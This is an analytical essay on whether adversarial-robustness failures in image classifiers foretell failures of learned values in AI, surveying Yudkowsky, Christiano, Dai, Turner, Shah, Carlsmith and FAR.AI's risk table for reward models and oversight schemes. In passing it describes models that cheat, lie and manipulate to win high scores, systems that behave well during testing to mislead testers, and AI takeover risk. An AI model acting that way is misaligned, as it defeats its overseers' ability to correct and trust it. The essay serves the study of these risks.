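The main dispute is whether better training could remove the errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, described this in 2018 as one of his two critical disagreements with Paul Christiano, who had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes both.

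Yudkowsky accepted that gradient descent could produce human-level ability, but expected it to leave "weird squiggles" in the learned function, where inputs that look typical of the training data are not treated as people intended. He predicted that when people began trying to build general AI with machine learning, every competitive training method would leave squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find, and that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. He still supported research on the problem, and recommended giving Goodfellow a billion dollars if Goodfellow could use it productively.

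Yudkowsky also worried that a training process powerful enough to reproduce human judgement in fine detail might no longer be a neutral tool like gradient descent, and might pursue aims of its own.

Christiano thought a network most likely needs more capacity, and hence more data, to classify every slightly altered image correctly than to classify most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

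Christiano's and Yudkowsky's predictions are compatible, because Christiano's sets no deadline or limit on resources, while Yudkowsky's is about what developers will have in time. Later research supports Christiano's claim that robustness takes larger networks and more data. It also supports Yudkowsky's doubts about computing power, since the fitted trend for CIFAR-10 approaches its 90% ceiling only with an unrealistic amount of computation. Yudkowsky has been right about timing so far, because altered images still mislead frontier models as of late 2026.

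But the 90% ceiling is close to human accuracy on the same attacked images. If people make most of the remaining errors too, those errors are not squiggles in Yudkowsky's sense, and Christiano could still be right about the limit.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024) leans cautiously towards Christiano's view, though Davis claims no expertise. One reason is an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits with larger and larger L2 budgets. Its accuracy held up until the budget was about 4, and by then many of the changes made sense to people. The attack deleted part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or removed the middle left of an 8 to make a 3. Davis also cites the perceptual wormholes, where changes computed with robust networks altered what people saw. Both results suggest that adversarial training can move a network's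 boundaries towards human ones.

This evidence now looks weaker than it did in 2024. Handwritten digits are the easiest case, and some of the altered digits still contained specks that mean nothing to people. Reznik and colleagues have since found many pictures that robust classifiers and people label differently.

### What adversarial training would need

Wei Dai replied to Davis that adversarial training seems to treat symptoms by teaching a network to rely less on particular features. In Dai's view, the underlying problem is that the network learned something other than what people wanted. Dai also doubted that anyone could apply the method to human values, because it needs a limit on what the attacker may do and correct labels for the attacked inputs.

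For images, a norm can limit how much an attacker changes a photograph, and a slightly altered photograph keeps its correct label. No comparable measure of distance exists for plans. Changing one digit can turn a safe dose of medicine into a lethal one, while two plans with no words in common can have the same result. Dai suggests that if the "attacker" is a superintelligent system deciding how to change the world, the limit might have to allow any change.

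Developers could instead ask people to judge each new situation, but this would be slow and expensive, and human values may have adversarial inputs of their own. Dai therefore thinks the problem requires more than adversarial training, namely a better understanding of how to reason about philosophical questions. This could help correct errors in human values and extend those values to unfamiliar situations, but nobody has a method for it yet.

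In the discussion that followed, another commenter argued that Dai was expecting too much of a single network, because people do not handle unfamiliar situations through raw perception alone either. They also reflect, experiment and tell one another what they have learned. The commenter added that vision models become more like people as they get larger, and cited the stronger preference for shape over texture in a very large vision transformer.

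Dai asked whether larger models resemble people because of their size or because researchers deliberately corrected a known difference. He also asked whether the resemblance holds on inputs unlike the models' training data. Dai pointed out that a remedy that arrives ten years after the first transformative AI systems may be too late.

A system that can reflect might catch errors that a simple classifier cannot. But more reasoning did not consistently protect GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 from altered pictures, so reflection isn't a reliable defence yet.

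*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures from November 2026 in which Paul Christiano describes a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He would put the chance at about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he calls any such number subjective. A month earlier, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he said that reinforcement learning from human feedback is very hard to scale and will probably break down at some point.

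All of this is compatible with the 2018 prediction. Christiano's main worry in the lectures is that training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Someone can share this worry and still believe that adversarial training would make image classifiers robust if they had enough capacity and data.

### Whether learned concepts leave things out

Early writers on AI alignment often warned that a list of human values with one item missing could lead to disaster. For example, an AI system that valued good experiences but had nothing like boredom might fill the universe with copies of the single best experience it could find.

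Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has pointed out that learned models rarely leave things out the way a programmer might. A programmer writing rules for drawing a face might forget the nostrils, but image generators produce photorealistic faces without anyone listing the parts. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* adds that language models put English adjectives in the right order, although their designers never programmed the rule and may not have known it. If a network can learn what a face is from examples, perhaps it can learn what people value in the same way.

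Yudkowsky's argument has also changed. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes in a 2025 essay on whether safe AI systems need human-like motives, Yudkowsky says that current methods are not good enough to get all but one human value right. He thinks the more likely problem is a learned goal that is roughly right on the training data but whose highest-scoring outcome outside that data is far from what people hoped for.

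Face generators are weak evidence against this version. As another commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* replied, a generator is trained on many examples from a distribution and produces one more. We would not expect that task to turn up the strangest inputs. A system that maximises a score searches for the most extreme case, which may be unlike every example it was trained on.

The image generator in *Pref-GRPO* had already learned what normal pictures look like, but it still produced over-saturated ones because of errors in the score it was trained to maximize.

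Someone could combine the two approaches by asking a generator for a typical example of a very good outcome. This works well for unusual pictures, such as an animal in a setting that no photograph shows, but the commenter explains why it might fail for much rarer outcomes. Suppose a player presses the buttons of a video game at random for 20 minutes. The chance of beating even the first minor boss may be less than one in 10¹⁰⁰, so a million such games will almost certainly include no wins. If someone asks a model trained on those games for a typical winning game, its output will depend entirely on how it generalises.

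Grace's point therefore rebuts the fear that networks can't learn complicated human concepts, but it does not show that the learned concepts would stay accurate when a system searches for whatever fits them best.

### Values that steer a search

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, agrees that a scoring function is very unlikely to withstand a powerful search for its errors. Turner concludes that developers should avoid building systems whose only aim is to find highly rated plans.

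Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares only about how highly the mother would rate each plan. As this child becomes cleverer, it finds flaws in her judgement and looks for ways to exploit them, such as an argument so persuasive that she would give any plan a top rating. The other child cares about working hard. That value influences what the child does and thinks about next, so the child has no reason to look for plans that merely resemble hard work.

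In Turner's account, a value is a set of influences on decisions in particular situations, not a single number to maximise. Someone who likes sweets might buy them when hungry and look up when another person mentions them. If one of these habits disappeared, the person would still like sweets. By contrast, when a powerful search maximises a scoring function, the function has to be accurate for every plan the search can reach.

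A system that can think about its own thinking would also have a reason to avoid plans that exploit its errors. If it values diamonds, it can predict that searching for plans it would wrongly judge to produce diamonds would result in fewer diamonds, so it looks for better ways to make them instead. Similarly, people usually compare a few plans that seem sensible, so they rarely come across the plan that would best exploit flaws in their judgement.

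Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objects that any highly capable system must select strongly among plans, however it does so internally. If its values are slightly wrong, it will select strongly for the wrong thing. The mother might raise a child who values difficult work instead of doing well at school, and who takes harder and harder courses with worse and worse grades. Developers who mistake pictures of diamonds for real diamonds might reward a system for the pictures, and so teach it to value them.

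A system that values the right thing might still have reason to test the limits of its own concepts. Shah imagines a diamond-making system that finds a cheaper process that leaves some impurities. The system has to decide how impure a crystal can be and still count as a diamond. Because the savings across all its factories would be huge, it has a reason to examine borderline cases closely, even though it isn't trying to fool itself. Shah also points out that a scoring function can have errors, as long as it is robust enough that the system using it cannot exploit them.

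Turner and Shah are partly describing different stages. Turner explains how a system that already has good values could plan without searching for their flaws, and does not extend the criticism to using a score during training. Shah asks how developers would give a system those values. The CoinRun agent illustrates Shah's worry, because it learned the wrong goal without searching for errors in a score. Turner's account weakens the premise that a capable planner must search for the highest possible score, but it leaves open whether training can produce the values the account assumes.

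### Following instructions instead of maximising values

Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote the 2025 essay shortly before joining Anthropic, accepts that slightly wrong long-term values would be disastrous if a system maximised them hard enough. He proposes building systems that follow instructions safely, which includes letting people shut them down and never trying to seize power. Such a system can get more things wrong without causing a disaster.

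Adversarial examples show that an image classifier's concept of a cat differs from ours, but the classifier can still recognise nearly every ordinary cat, including many in new kinds of picture. Creating the most cat-like image possible would take a much closer match to the human concept. Carlsmith thinks safe behaviour is more like recognising cats. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action possible.

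Carlsmith imagines an AI system whose motive is "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. This need not make the system dangerous. Two honest people may disagree about strange hypothetical cases and still both be trustworthy in the situations they actually face. Even if the most "schmonest" action differs from the most honest one, neither has to involve taking over the world. Critics would have to show that slightly wrong rules lead to catastrophic behaviour rather than odd behaviour, and Carlsmith has not seen a good argument that they do.

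There is a difficulty with treating honesty as a filter when the system also has an ambitious goal. Suppose that someone instructs it to make as much money as possible without being dishonest. If h(a) is its learned honesty score for an action a, and t is the lowest score it accepts, the system looks for

max profit(a), over every action a with h(a) ≥ t

The system's search can exploit errors in the honesty filter h even though the system isn't maximising h. If dishonesty is profitable, the most profitable actions that pass the filter may be dishonest ones that h wrongly accepts. An attack on an image classifier has much the same form, because the attacker needs only an image on the wrong side of the boundary, not the most cat-like image. Image classifiers are useful despite adversarial examples mainly because most people who use them are not searching for their errors.

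Carlsmith recognises the problem that alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour, in which a rule blocks one harmful route to a system's goal and the system finds a similar route that the rule does not cover. The rule also needs the right weight. If it is too weak, the goal overrides it, and if it is too strong, the system becomes too cautious to be useful. A system's concepts may also change as it learns more, so that an old rule no longer applies as intended. The system might even behave well during testing to mislead its testers.

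Part of Carlsmith's answer is to limit what the system can do, so that it has few harmful options. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the essay criticises, expect a superintelligent system to constantly face situations unlike those in its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith replies that developers might increase a system's abilities only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it thoroughly at that level before giving it more freedom. The change from safe to dangerous situations could then be much smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares assume.

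Carlsmith's optimism rests partly on how well AI systems in 2025 followed instructions in new situations. But Christiano and Wiblin later described models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores, and that sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. This shows that models can fail to follow instructions when a score rewards something else, though that is different from pursuing strange long-term goals.

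Carlsmith does not claim the approach is safe enough to rely on. A system that could destroy the world must be far more reliable than an image classifier, and Carlsmith thinks people should try very hard to avoid depending on superintelligent systems whose motives they do not understand.

### Training schemes that depend on other models

Many plans for aligning an AI system use other AI systems to train or check it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls these "helpers" and the system that will act in the world the "main system". For example, a reward model is a helper, and the chatbot that developers train with it is the main system. FAR.AI's researchers rated how easily the main system could exploit errors in its helper and how much incentive it would have to do so.

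| Scheme | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people to judge answers | Medium | High | High |
| Repeatedly imitating a team of copies of a model | High | Low | Medium |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Auditing tools that only check a finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

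The two riskiest schemes reward the main system directly for a high score from the helper, so training encourages it to exploit the helper's errors. Scalable oversight helps when people alone would miss a problem, but not when an answer fools both the people and the AI that assists them.

Imitation is safer because the main system only has to match examples, and it typically fails by copying them too closely. But simple imitation tends to stop at about human ability. To exceed that level, developers can let copies of a model work on a problem together and train a new model to imitate the result. The copies have a reason to avoid asking one another questions that would cause errors, but one bad answer could still spread through the group.

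A one-off audit gives the main system little opportunity to learn to fool it, since no training signal rewards the system for passing. The risk that an unsafe system passes grows if developers respond to a failed audit by changing the training and trying again, which they may well do with an expensive model. Each attempt then selects for a system that passes, whether or not it is safe.

These ratings are judgements from 2023, but the later experiments with gibberish fit the high rating for reward models.

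FAR.AI also estimated when researchers would make AI systems robust enough that nobody could exploit them to cause a catastrophe. It gave a 20% chance that this would happen before transformative AI, 45% afterwards and 35% never. One reason for hope was that AI could take over part of the research. Another was that cryptographers had designed ciphers that held, after decades in which code-breakers defeated one cipher after another. FAR.AI nevertheless favoured methods that would keep a system safe even if its helpers had errors, because far fewer people were working on such methods.

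### How far vision resembles the alignment problem

Fort, who helped design the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence, has argued that adversarial robustness in vision is a small version of alignment. In both cases, people want to teach a machine something they can do but cannot fully explain, such as recognising a tortoise or telling good outcomes from bad ones. They supply examples, and the machine agrees with them on nearly every ordinary test, but a deliberate search finds many disagreements.

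Fort thinks that adversarial training removes these disagreements one by one and can't keep up with their number. The same applies to safety training for chatbots, whose users keep finding new ways round it. Vision is easier to study because it has precise tests, so Fort sees it as a good place to try ideas before applying them to more general systems. Fort's own defence supports at least this last point. Other researchers measured how much of its claimed robustness was real, and Fort identified an error in their measurement, whereas no test of whether an AI system shares human values is nearly as precise.

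A system acting in the world has much coarser control than an attacker who sets pixel values, which makes learned values look safer than image classifiers. But a planner's search isn't limited to small changes to an existing input. Fooling images and the attacks on KataGo are therefore closer to the alignment problem than the slightly altered panda image is.

Adversarial robustness is an easier problem in image recognition than in systems that pursue learned values, because people can label an altered photo of a panda more easily than they can judge an unfamiliar future. But having the correct answers doesn't guarantee robustness. The rules of Go determine who has won, yet the Go program KataGo's defences against adversarial attacks still failed.

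Researchers usually attack a fixed network. Developers can correct a reward model while they use it, as in the Atari experiments. Correction works if people notice the bad behaviour and respond before it does lasting harm. FAR.AI warns that a system may find errors in its reward model faster than people can fix them.

The strongest image attacks also assume full access to the network's weights. Training against a reward model usually provides only scores, but scores were enough to find the high-scoring gibberish. A planner can use its own value function to score as many plans as time allows, so keeping the weights secret would not protect that function. Secrecy is more useful for an outside audit, provided the developers do not keep retraining the system until it passes.
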